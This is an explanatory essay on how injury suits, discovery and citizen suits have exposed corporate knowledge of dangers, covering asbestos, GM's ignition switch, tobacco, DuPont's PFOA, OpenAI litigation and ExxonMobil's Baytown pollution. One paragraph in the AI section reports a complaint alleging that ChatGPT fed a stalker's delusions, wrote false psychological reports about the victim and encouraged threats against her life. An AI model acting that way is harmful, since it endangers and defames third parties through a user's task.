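A car crash injures people immediately, while asbestos can take decades to make someone ill. Builders and shipyards used the mineral widely because it resists heat. People who breathe its fibers can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. British doctors described asbestosis in the 1920s.

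Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation at plants along the Texas-Louisiana border from 1936 until 1969, when he became too ill to work. He knew the dust was unpleasant but testified that he thought it dissolved in the lungs. Workers' compensation laws generally barred employees from suing their employers, so Borel's lawyer, Ward Stephenson, sued the companies that made the insulation. Stephenson had already tried and lost a similar case for another insulator. Borel died of mesothelioma in 1970, before his case reached a jury, and his widow continued it.

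Regulators had done little by then. A private association of industrial hygienists recommended an exposure limit in the 1940s, but the federal government had no agency for workplace safety in general until it created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. OSHA issued its first asbestos limit in 1971 and tightened it the next year. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, did not put a warning on its insulation until 1964, 28 years after Borel started work.

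In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict for Borel's widow. Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, test its products, and warn the workers who use them. The companies also argued that no one could tell whose fibers had made Borel ill. The court let the jury hold all of them liable, since the disease builds up with each exposure and Borel had worked with all their products. Without this ruling, the same argument could have defeated almost every insulation worker's suit, because few workers had used only one brand.

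The jury set Borel's damages at $79,436, and earlier settlements reduced the remaining companies' combined share to less than $60,000. No large company would change a product line over that sum, but thousands of other workers had the same diseases and could now use the same legal theory and medical evidence. Johns-Manville faced about 16,500 suits when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still solvent by ordinary accounting, but it expected the claims to cost at least $2 billion, more than its net worth.

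The bankruptcy court stopped the suits against Johns-Manville and moved the claims to a trust, which took over much of the company's stock and began paying victims in 1988. The trust soon ran short of money. From 1995 it paid 10 percent of the value it assigned to each claim, and later less, so a company with billions of dollars in sales was in effect judgment-proof for many victims. Johns-Manville survived as a maker of other building products.

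Claims spread to companies that had used asbestos in their products or buildings. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) counts about 730,000 claimants through 2002 and estimates that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion, of which claimants received about 42 percent after legal costs on both sides. At least 73 companies had gone bankrupt by 2004. Some later claimants had only mild signs of exposure and no disability, and they competed for money with people who were dying.

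American asbestos use peaked at about 803,000 metric tons in 1973 and fell by more than half by 1980, according to the U.S. Geological Survey. The *Borel* decision also came in 1973, but so did a federal ban on spraying most asbestos insulation, and OSHA's limits were already making asbestos more expensive to handle. The suits seem to have mattered more later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but the appeals court that had decided *Borel* overturned most of the ban in 1991. Companies kept abandoning asbestos anyway, although the EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type still imported, until 2024. Fear of further suits is a plausible reason, along with cheaper substitutes and the material's reputation.

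None of this could undo past exposure. By the time *Borel* made the risk expensive, people who had worked with asbestos in Second World War shipyards had carried the fibers in their lungs for about thirty years. About 2,600 Americans died of mesothelioma in 2015, more than four decades after the ruling. A suit usually has to wait for an injury, and if the injury takes thirty years to appear, managers can retire long before the company pays for their decisions.

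### The General Motors ignition switch

In a more recent car case, a lawsuit uncovered a danger that the regulator and many people inside the company had failed to understand. In the early 2000s GM fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags switched off just when a crash had become more likely.

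GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2005. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM later hired to investigate, found that they had classed it as a customer convenience problem rather than a safety problem, partly because they did not realize that it disabled the airbags. They rejected a fix that would have cost about a dollar per car. GM told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. In 2006 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. GM staff who later wondered why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones could find no record of a change.

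Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt lost power, slid across the road and collided with another car. Her parents hired a local lawyer, Lance Cooper, and sued GM. Data from the car showed that the key had slipped into the "accessory" position just before the crash. Cooper hired an engineer, Mark Hood, who at first could not explain why. Hood then bought a replacement switch from a GM dealer and compared it with the one from Melton's car. They had the same part number, but the new one took more force to turn. Hood took both apart and found that the new switch had a longer plunger inside.

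In April 2013 Cooper questioned DeGiorgio, who denied under oath that he knew about any change. Cooper had photographs of the two parts. GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury might award punitive damages, and GM settled that September for a reported $5 million. Meanwhile, GM had hired its own expert, who confirmed Hood's finding, and had asked the supplier for its records. In February 2014 GM began a recall that grew to about 2.6 million cars.

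NHTSA had missed several chances to find the defect. In 2007, investigators it had commissioned to study a crash that killed two teenagers in Wisconsin noted that the key was in the accessory position and mentioned GM's advice to dealers. That year an official proposed formally investigating airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, but an agency panel saw no clear trend and declined. Congressional investigators later found that agency staff had misunderstood how the airbags worked and had overlooked information in their own files. NHTSA was tracking millions of vehicles, while Hood had one car to explain and a client willing to pay for the work.

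The Melton settlement was a small part of what GM eventually paid. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid about $595 million. GM also paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case, compared with a $35 million civil penalty from NHTSA, the largest the law then allowed. GM paid nearly all of this after the recall. The suit mattered mostly because it exposed the part change, after which GM could no longer treat the problem as unexplained.

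Babcock's complaint about juries has little force here, because no jury had to invent a design rule. The original switch did not meet GM's own specification, and GM had already approved a better one. The suit led GM to repair the old cars, which were still on the road four years after Melton's death and about eight years after DeGiorgio approved the new part. It did not improve new cars, which had used the stronger switch for years.

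### How far the histories can be trusted

In these cases, lawyers for injured people found or passed on information that regulators had missed or had not acted on. That information helped bring about recalls in the Pinto and ignition-switch cases, and it made thousands of later asbestos suits cheaper. Tamura quoted a law professor's remark that later plaintiffs often ride "on the coattails of the firstcomers", who pay to prove the misconduct. The order of events also rules out some simple explanations, such as that the Grimshaw verdict forced Ford to redesign new Pintos.

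Readers can't tell from these case histories how often suits fail. Historians and journalists write much more about *Borel* than about the insulator whose case Stephenson lost, and a family that accepts a confidential settlement may leave no public record. If Cooper's clients had settled before Hood bought the second switch, the Melton case might now look like another unexplained crash. Nobody knows how many such cases exist for each one that leads to a recall, so readers who judge by the famous ones will overestimate an advocate's chances.

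The histories also don't show what would have happened without the suits. NHTSA might have pursued the Pinto after the magazine article alone, though the article drew on the plaintiffs' evidence. GM had opened its own inquiry into the Cobalt's airbags in 2011 and might eventually have compared the switches. The European Union required its members to ban asbestos by 2005 without a wave of injury suits on the American scale, so a country can evidently get rid of the material in other ways. But American regulators had tried and failed to impose a broad ban, and the suits may have helped get rid of asbestos in the United States.

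## Internal documents that lawsuits have disclosed

Lance Cooper's engineer was able to expose GM's change to its ignition switch because dealers sold the new part. More often, the only proof of what a company knew is in its own files, and outsiders need a court's help to see them.

Suppose the injured scooter rider's lawyer wants to know how the brake controller performed in testing. The lawyer sends the manufacturer requests for documents, perhaps every test report and every email about the results. In federal court the company generally has 30 days to respond. It can object that a request is irrelevant, too vague or too expensive for what the case is worth, and the two sides bargain over whose files to search and for which years. If they can't agree, the lawyer can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order the company to hand over the documents. A company that disobeys the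 order risks a fine, or an instruction letting jurors assume that the missing documents would have hurt its case. The lawyer can also take depositions, in which engineers and managers answer questions under oath, normally for up to seven hours each.

The company may withhold privileged documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, and a related rule protects most of what lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The company has to list each withheld item in a privilege log. The rider's lawyer can challenge an entry, but only without having read the document.

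Even the documents the company hands over may never become public. Judges often sign protective orders that bar the lawyers from showing confidential material to anyone outside the case, and plaintiffs tend to agree to them because fighting them causes delay. Most documents become public only when a lawyer files them with a motion or shows them to a jury, and a judge can seal some of those too. If the company settles before then, it can require the rider to keep the terms secret and the lawyers to return its files, so the next injured rider has to seek them again.

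Once a document is public, others can reuse it with almost no effort. Another plaintiff's lawyer can ask for it by name, a reporter can quote it, and a regulator can demand the rest of the file.

### How cigarette makers kept winning

For forty years, cigarette makers paid nothing to the smokers who sued them. In *Decades of Deceit*, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) attribute this largely to the secrecy of the companies' files. They represented Minnesota in its lawsuit against the industry, so their account is partisan, but it quotes the companies' own papers at length.

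The first tobacco suits followed studies in the early 1950s that linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies answered that nobody had proved the link. In a 1960 trial, the jury sided with R.J. Reynolds, and the judge later said he was sure the jurors had never got past the question of what caused the smoker's cancer. In 1953, a Reynolds scientist, Claude Teague, had surveyed the research and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the connection. In 1958, three British scientists toured the American industry and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues think such papers would surely have changed the 1960 verdict. That may be too confident, because Teague was reviewing literature that the plaintiff's experts could also read, though jurors who doubted those experts might have believed the company's own scientist.

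By the 1980s every pack carried a warning, and the companies argued that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. That defense is much weaker if nicotine is addictive. The general counsel of Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, had written in a 1963 letter that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it, but smokers' lawyers didn't have that letter either.

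The smokers' lawyers were also running out of money. In 1983 three New Jersey law firms agreed to bring a group of smokers' cases for contingency fees. They filed eight, and about ten years later they had spent roughly $1.2 million on expenses and more than $5 million worth of staff time, according to Judge Lechner's opinion in *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1993). Only *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* had produced a verdict for the plaintiff, and an appeals court set aside the $400,000 award. One of the firms estimated that the later pretrial work, the four-month trial and the appeals in that case alone cost about $3.5 million.

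The firm still paying asked the court for permission to drop another case, Susan Haines's. Haines objected and quoted a 1988 memo in which J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, explained why nine smokers' cases in California had collapsed. Paraphrasing General Patton, Jordan wrote that the company had won not by spending all its own money but "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his".

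Lechner called that attitude intolerable but made the firm stay on, partly because *Cipollone* had already forced the industry to release thousands of pages, which would make the Haines case cheaper to prepare. The firm cited the same disclosures as a reason to leave, arguing that the public and Congress now knew the truth about the industry and would still know it even if Haines never got a trial. That might have satisfied an advocate, but Haines had sued over a death and still had no verdict.

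### The Minnesota documents

In 1994 Mississippi and Minnesota sued the tobacco industry to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. The argument that smokers had chosen to smoke was weaker against a state, and a state could afford a longer legal fight than a smoker's family could. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, a health insurer, joined Minnesota's suit.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, had already leaked about 4,000 pages of secret industry documents. Copies reached Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. *The move to open* recounts that the industry sued over them and lost. The university's library kept the papers available. Many lawyers thought plaintiffs needed no other documents. The companies offered Minnesota only what they had produced in earlier cases, which for Brown & Williamson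 was 1,350 pages.

Minnesota's lawyers refused the offer and eventually got more than four million pages from that company and about 35 million from the industry as a whole. They had to file repeated motions to compel, and the companies' lawyers claimed not to understand terms in the requests such as "addictive" and "smoking and health". The volume of pages was also an obstacle. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, recalls reading through thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. The trial judge calculated that five lawyers would need nine years to read nine million pages if each read a page a minute for twelve hours a day.

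The plaintiffs searched them partly by using the companies' own indexes. After *Cipollone*, the industry's lawyers had begun cataloging its papers on smoking and health, and R.J. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on the work. The companies argued that the indexes were protected because lawyers had made them for litigation. The judge ordered them to hand over only the factual entries, such as each document's date, author and title. They did so 16 months later, after a failed appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court.

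Minnesota's lawyers expected the most damaging papers to be among those the companies called privileged. In 1955 a Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, wrote a report titled "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies". In its log, the company described the report only as a scientist's report that would help its lawyers give advice about "a smoking and health issue". Minnesota argued that scientific findings do not become legal advice just because a lawyer keeps them. It also relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. The courts accepted both arguments for many of the documents. Reviewing the documents line by line was impractical, so a court-appointed official ruled on them by category.

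On April 6, 1998, well into the trial, the Supreme Court refused to block the release, and the companies surrendered about 39,000 documents. They settled on May 8, just before the jury was due to deliberate. Minnesota was to receive about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. The companies also agreed to take down their billboards in the state and to keep open two public document depositories, in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. According to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008), the companies said they settled because they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota, where the consumer laws were tough and they thought the judge was biased. The documents may also have been a reason, since a company has more to fear from an unfriendly court when the evidence against it is strong.

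### The settlement with 46 states

Other states had sued by then, and their lawyers were using the same documents. Minnesota's team had copied 1 to 2 percent of the pages in the Minneapolis depository as possible trial exhibits, and Walburn reports that every other state suing the industry obtained those copies.

In November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled with the four largest cigarette makers. Minnesota, Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled separately. The companies promised annual payments with no end date. *A Complex Achievement* reports that the payments were originally expected to total $206 billion through 2025, but the Washington State Office of the Attorney General estimates the actual total at about $171 billion. The payments shrink when cigarette sales fall. The companies also raised their prices, so smokers bore much of the cost.

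*The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, lists the settlement's limits on marketing. Tobacco companies could no longer use cartoon characters such as Joe Camel, advertise on billboards or buses, pay for cigarettes to appear in films, or sell clothing with their logos. They could sponsor one event a year under a brand name, but not a football or baseball league. They also agreed to finance a $1.45 billion public education fund and publish their litigation documents. Tobacco Control Laws, a legal database, adds that they accepted limits on lobbying and closed three trade groups.

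Advocates who had failed to get such rules through Congress would have counted the settlement as a large victory, but it did not regulate cigarettes themselves. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over their contents until 2009. The U.S. Justice Department filed a separate racketeering case in 1999, and in 2006 a judge ordered the companies to publish statements correcting their past deceptions. After years of appeals, the first of these appeared on television in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

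The public archive kept growing. *Open doorway to truth* counts about 70 million pages released under the Minnesota and national settlements. Researchers have used the archive to study questions that no plaintiff had raised. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* describes how Lee and Collin studied British American Tobacco's papers in the Guildford depository and found signs of large-scale cigarette smuggling into China.

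### One farmer's suit against DuPont

State governments backed the tobacco suits, but litigation over PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon, began with a cattle farmer named Wilbur Tennant. His cows were dying beside a creek that ran from a DuPont landfill near Parkersburg, West Virginia. No local lawyer would help him, so he took videotapes of the cows to Robert Bilott, a lawyer in Ohio who normally defended companies in pollution cases. Bilott filed suit in 1999.

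DuPont resisted handing over its files on PFOA, so Bilott got a court order for them. *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (Nathaniel Rich, The New York Times, 2016) describes Bilott spending months on the office floor, putting more than 110,000 pages in date order. DuPont had studied the chemical's effects on animals and workers for decades. In 1991 its scientists set an internal safety limit for PFOA in drinking water. The company then found three times that amount in a local supply and did not tell the people drinking the water.

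DuPont settled with the Tennants, and under different terms its files might have stayed private. But in 2001 Bilott sent the EPA and other agencies a 972-page letter and attached the key documents. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving the government such material, but the court refused. The EPA then accused DuPont of failing to report what it knew, and the company paid $16.5 million to resolve the case in 2005. The agency had not regulated PFOA and had relied largely on manufacturers to report dangers.

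The Tennant suit also helped people who had never met the family. Joe Kiger, a teacher, had been asking officials about PFOA in his tap water for months when someone at the EPA mentioned Bilott (Type Investigations, 2015). In 2001, Bilott filed a class action on behalf of the roughly 70,000 people in the area with contaminated water. In a 2004 settlement, DuPont committed more than $350 million to water filters, health research and medical monitoring, according to *Settlement in Principle Announced in DuPont C-8 Personal Injury Litigation* by Taft, Bilott's law firm.

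The class needed the research because DuPont's files could not prove that PFOA had made any particular person ill. Over 13 months in 2005 and 2006, *The C8 Health Project* collected medical histories and blood samples from 69,030 people. Their typical PFOA level was about six times the national figure. Three epidemiologists agreed on by both sides then judged, for each disease, whether a link to PFOA was more likely than not among class members. Betts (2014), in *PFOA and High Cholesterol*, lists the six conditions that met this test: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

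In suits by class members, DuPont had agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any condition the panel linked to it. In return, members gave up claims over other diseases. A patient with kidney cancer still had to show that PFOA had caused that tumor, but no longer had to pay to prove that it could cause kidney cancer. The first three juries awarded more than $18 million in total. In February 2017, DuPont (2017) announced that it and Chemours, a company it had spun off, would pay $670.7 million to settle about 3,550 suits, an average of about $189,000 each before legal fees. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

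Some scientists still dispute the panel's findings. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* argues that newer studies cast doubt on the links to kidney cancer and thyroid disease. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed PFOA as a human carcinogen in 2023, relying more on animal and laboratory evidence than on studies of patients. In 2024, the EPA set its first enforceable national limit for PFOA in drinking water, 23 years after Bilott's letter.

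### What a disclosed document can prove

Internal documents are good evidence of what a company knew. In 1970 David Hardy, a tobacco industry lawyer, warned Brown & Williamson that documents showing "actual knowledge" of the risk of smoking could largely prove a plaintiff's case and support punitive damages.

Documents are less reliable as a guide to what a company did, or why. The 39,000 papers released in Minnesota included a 1969 memo in which a research director at R.J. Reynolds offered to remove reports from the files if lawsuits made that necessary. But AP reported that nothing in court on the day the memo appeared suggested the company had removed any. Another of the papers describes how Philip Morris closed its nicotine laboratory and dismissed the scientist Victor DeNoble. The writer thought the likely cause was an unfavorable analysis by outside lawyers, but the paper dates the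 dismissal to spring 1984 and says the lawyers sent the analysis in July. The lawyers may have given the same advice earlier, but the analysis can't be the reason unless the company had already seen it by spring.

Lawyers also choose which pages anyone sees. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Collections* describes the set that Minnesota's team copied as "incriminating documents" the plaintiffs selected. That was the right way to prepare for trial, but a reader who sees only those pages can't tell how many colleagues disagreed with a damaging memo, or whether anyone acted on it. People misunderstood the Pinto memo for years because they read it out of context.

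The archive can also make a company look better than it was. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* warns that, because the companies destroyed documents, its findings probably understate what they did. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* found that companies were still withholding important drafts as privileged or confidential. The best protection against both errors is to check the files against outside evidence. In the smuggling research, Lee and Collin compared British American Tobacco's sales figures for China with official records of legal imports, and the gap between the two didn't depend on which memos anyone had selected.

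### Documents from AI companies

Meta's internal documents were evidence in the social media trials of 2026, and lawyers have begun to obtain similar material from AI companies. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has disclosed the most about how one of these companies was run. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a for-profit business.

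In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to trial, in a ruling that quoted documents the public would not otherwise have seen. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes two of them. In September 2017 a board member told Musk by email that Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote privately that he did not want to say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) In a deposition for the case, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed a 52-page memo in which he accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of repeated lying. Sutskever had written the memo for board members before they briefly removed Altman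 in 2023.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks. On May 18, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A related claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, failed as a result, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). So no court decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and readers have to judge for themselves whether Brockman's note records a plan to deceive Musk or an honest worry about deceiving him.

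Musk lost, but the documents stayed public, so a suit can inform people even when it fails. Few safety advocates could bring a similar suit. Fortune (2026) described Musk as the world's richest person, and he owned a competing AI company, so he could pay for two years of litigation without hoping to profit from damages. He also had legal standing because he had donated to OpenAI. The documents he obtained were mainly about control of the company and the money it would make, and much less about what OpenAI's engineers knew of dangers to users.

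Other plaintiffs, even well-funded ones, have had trouble getting material from OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that The New York Times and 16 other news organizations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, asked a court in July 2026 to punish the company for withholding evidence. California has since accused the company of withholding records too.

The publishers have also sought millions of users' conversations from OpenAI, which objected that handing them over would invade users' privacy. A judge rejected the objection in November 2025 because OpenAI would first remove identifying details and a protective order would limit who could read the conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

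Chat logs matter even more in injury suits. A chatbot keeps a record of what the user typed and how it replied, whereas a smoker had no record of each cigarette. Families can sometimes read these logs on a relative's phone before they sue, but someone outside the family whom the user threatened can't. In April 2026 an anonymous woman asked a California court for help against a former boyfriend. She alleged that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her, written false psychological reports that he sent to her family and colleagues, and encouraged him to threaten her life. The judge gave OpenAI four days to hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

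Her complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automated system had suspended the account months earlier, flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. If the logs match the complaint, her lawyers can use them to prove what the chatbot wrote. They will need OpenAI's internal records, and probably a deposition, to show what the employee knew and why the company restored the man's access.

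### When the company sends the subpoena

Companies can use discovery too, including against people who have not sued them. A party to a case can serve a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, on an outsider who may have relevant evidence. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that in 2025 OpenAI used Musk's suit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, many of them critics of its plan to restructure as a for-profit business.

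Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small AI safety group Encode, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin's account appears in *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is strongly critical of the company. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies, which Encode had supported. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin personally.

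Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by taking Musk's side. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors, and that it was normal for a deputy to deliver a subpoena. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The question about competitors was reasonable, since Musk owned one and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring. But a request limited to Encode's funding and its contacts with Musk would have answered it. Calvin's messages about a state transparency bill seem to have little bearing on promises that OpenAI's founders had made to Musk years earlier.

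Someone who receives a subpoena can object, and the sender then has to persuade a judge to enforce it. Federal rules also bar lawyers from putting an undue burden on outsiders. But even objecting usually takes a lawyer, and Tyler Johnston was the only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had published a critical report on OpenAI. A process server brought OpenAI's subpoena to his home in August 2025. Johnston said the company was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about its restructuring. He also said that insurers later refused to cover the group, one of them citing the subpoena. The Chronicle of Philanthropy has since listed the subpoenas among the reasons other nonprofit leaders are uneasy about OpenAI.

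## Enforcement records of environmental citizen suits

Robert Bilott needed a court order to see DuPont's files on PFOA. For many other pollutants, companies must regularly report to the government how much they release, and anyone can read the reports. Two federal statutes from the early 1970s let private citizens sue over violations revealed in those reports. Citizens have filed these suits for half a century, often enough that researchers can count them instead of relying on a few famous ones.

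### What the two statutes allow

According to Miller's *Private Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws Part I* (1983), Section 304 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 was the first provision to expressly let citizens enforce a federal statute. By 1983 Congress had put a similar provision into every later federal environmental statute except the one on pesticides. The sociologist Christopher Rea explains in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2025) that Congress did not expect federal agencies alone to enforce the new laws reliably.

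Section 304 of the Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue a polluter that breaks an emission limit or a permit condition. It also allows suits against the head of the EPA when the agency fails to do something the act requires, such as issuing a rule by a deadline. Section 505 of the Clean Water Act of 1972 does the same for water pollution, but the plaintiff must have an interest that the pollution harms or could harm.

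In most cases, a citizen must notify the EPA, the state and the polluter at least 60 days before suing. The notice gives the polluter time to comply and officials time to take over. If the EPA or the state has already gone to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the violation, the citizen cannot start a separate suit, but can join the government's case if it is in federal court.

A citizen who wins receives no damages. The judge can order the polluter to comply and to pay civil penalties, which go to the U.S. Treasury. In air cases, the judge can instead direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit health or the environment. The judge can also make the polluter pay the citizen's reasonable legal and expert fees. Lawyers in a citizen suit can expect only to be paid for their work, and only if they succeed, whereas the injured scooter rider's lawyers hoped for 40 percent of a large award.

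### Proof from the company's own reports

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge waste into a river. The permit usually sets numerical limits on particular pollutants and requires the holder to test its own wastewater and report the results. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists this reporting and the ease of proving a violation among the factors that favor citizen suits under the act.

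Suppose a metal-plating shop's permit limits zinc to 1 milligram per liter on any day, and its reports for the past year show higher readings on 40 days. A volunteer can find the violations by comparing the reports with the permit. The shop can hardly dispute figures that it measured and signed, and knowingly falsifying them is a crime. The maximum penalty for violations after January 12, 2009, was $37,500 each, according to California's State Water Resources Control Board, and it has since risen with inflation. At $37,500 per violation, the shop could owe up to $1.5 million.

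The volunteer does not have to prove that the zinc killed a fish or made anyone ill. The cancer patients in the hypothetical factory town all lost on that kind of question. If the factory had exceeded a permit limit, a court could have penalized it in a citizen suit without deciding whether it had made anyone ill.

### Two Supreme Court rulings

Section 505 covers a polluter that is "alleged to be in violation", and the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987). A meat-packing plant had repeatedly exceeded its limits for five pollutants between 1981 and 1984, but its last recorded violation came several weeks before the plaintiffs sued. Relying on the phrase's present tense, the Court ruled that citizens cannot sue over wholly past violations, but can sue if they allege in good faith that the violations are continuous or intermittent.

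After *Gwaltney*, a company that receives a notice and permanently fixes the problem within 60 days can usually avoid a penalty. The pollution stops, but the company keeps whatever it saved by polluting before the notice, so it has little reason to comply earlier. The group that found the violations may also have no way to recover its costs. In 1990 Congress changed the Clean Air Act to allow suits over repeated past violations, but it did not make the same change to the Clean Water Act.

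The second ruling helped plaintiffs. Laidlaw, a waste company, ran an incinerator in South Carolina that broke its permit limit on mercury 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue, Laidlaw's lawyer persuaded the state to sue Laidlaw first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the notice period ran out. The trial judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution, let the group's suit continue and imposed a penalty of $405,800, less than half of the roughly $1.1 million Laidlaw had saved by not complying.

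In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), Laidlaw argued that the group's members had no injury, and therefore no standing, because the trial judge had found no proof that its mercury discharges harmed the environment. The Supreme Court disagreed, even though it had tightened the constitutional limits on standing in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). It held that some members were injured because they had stopped swimming or fishing in the river out of reasonable fear of the pollution. It also held that a penalty can help such people even though the money goes to the Treasury, because the penalty deters further violations.

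### Environment Texas v. ExxonMobil

The largest penalty in a Clean Air Act citizen suit came from a case over Exxon's complex in Baytown, Texas, near Houston. It is the biggest petroleum and petrochemical complex in the country, and some homes are about a mile from its fence. The advocacy groups Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued in December 2010. The opinions reprinted in ExxonMobil's *Petition Appendix* (2025) describe nearly ten million pounds of unauthorized pollution between October 2005 and September 2013. Texas requires companies to record such releases and report the larger ones, and Exxon agreed that spreadsheets based on its own records were accurate.

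The plaintiffs still needed a 13-day trial with 25 witnesses, because the two sides disagreed about which violations counted and how large the penalty should be. Judge David Hittner at first found that only a few of the violations counted and imposed no penalty. An appeals court reversed him in 2016, and he then recalculated the penalty twice.

| Judgment | Days of violation | Penalty | Penalty per day |
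|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A few | $0 | $0 |
| 2017 | 16,386 | $19,951,278 | $1,218 |
| 2021 | 3,651 | $14,251,302 | $3,903 |

The count can exceed the number of days in the period because each pollutant that went over its limit on a given day counted as a separate day of violation. The count fell to 3,651 because the appeals court said in 2020 that the groups needed standing for each violation. They had to show that each one could have affected their members, for example by causing smoke or a chemical smell in nearby neighborhoods. They did not have to prove that it had made anyone ill. Hittner thought most of the violations were not serious for public health, but he penalized Exxon because there were so many and the total release was so large.

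At an average maximum of $35,000 a day, Exxon could have been fined $127.8 million for 3,651 days of violations. Hittner instead started from what Exxon had gained by delaying four projects to reduce emissions. An economist estimated that gain at $11,746,234 by November 2013, growing by $61,066 a month, which brought it to $14,249,940 after another 41 months. Hittner added 10 percent, compared with 50 percent in 2017, and subtracted $1,423,632 that Exxon had already paid to state and county authorities, leaving a penalty of $14,251,302. Because both penalties started from the same gain, the penalty fell by only 29 percent even though the number of days fell by 78 percent.

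This method takes back the profit from delay but adds little to deter future delays. Under the 1/p rule, a penalty of 1.1 times the gain makes delay unprofitable only if the company expects to pay it more than 91 percent of the time. Exxon also paid its own lawyers for more than 14 years and had to cover the plaintiffs' fees. But Hittner stopped counting the gain in April 2017. At the same monthly rate, waiting until the case ended in June 2025 was worth about another $6 million to Exxon, before subtracting any interest on the judgment.

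The case was so slow partly because Exxon persuaded the appeals court to have all its active judges rehear it. In December 2024, more than 18 months after hearing arguments, they upheld the $14.25 million penalty in a single paragraph that mainly cited the delay. Jaffe (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Really Doesn’t Want to Decide Who*, counts nine votes out of 17 to affirm but only one judge who preferred the 2021 judgment. Seven of the nine wanted to restore the larger 2017 penalty. The ruling did not resolve the dispute over standing, so the next group to sue a Texas refinery may have to argue it again.

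On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear Exxon's appeal, which made the penalty final, according to the Harris County Attorney (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Cases Seeking to Narrow Citizen Suit Enforcement* reports that the Court also turned down a Clean Water Act case that day, although the federal government had urged it to hear the case.

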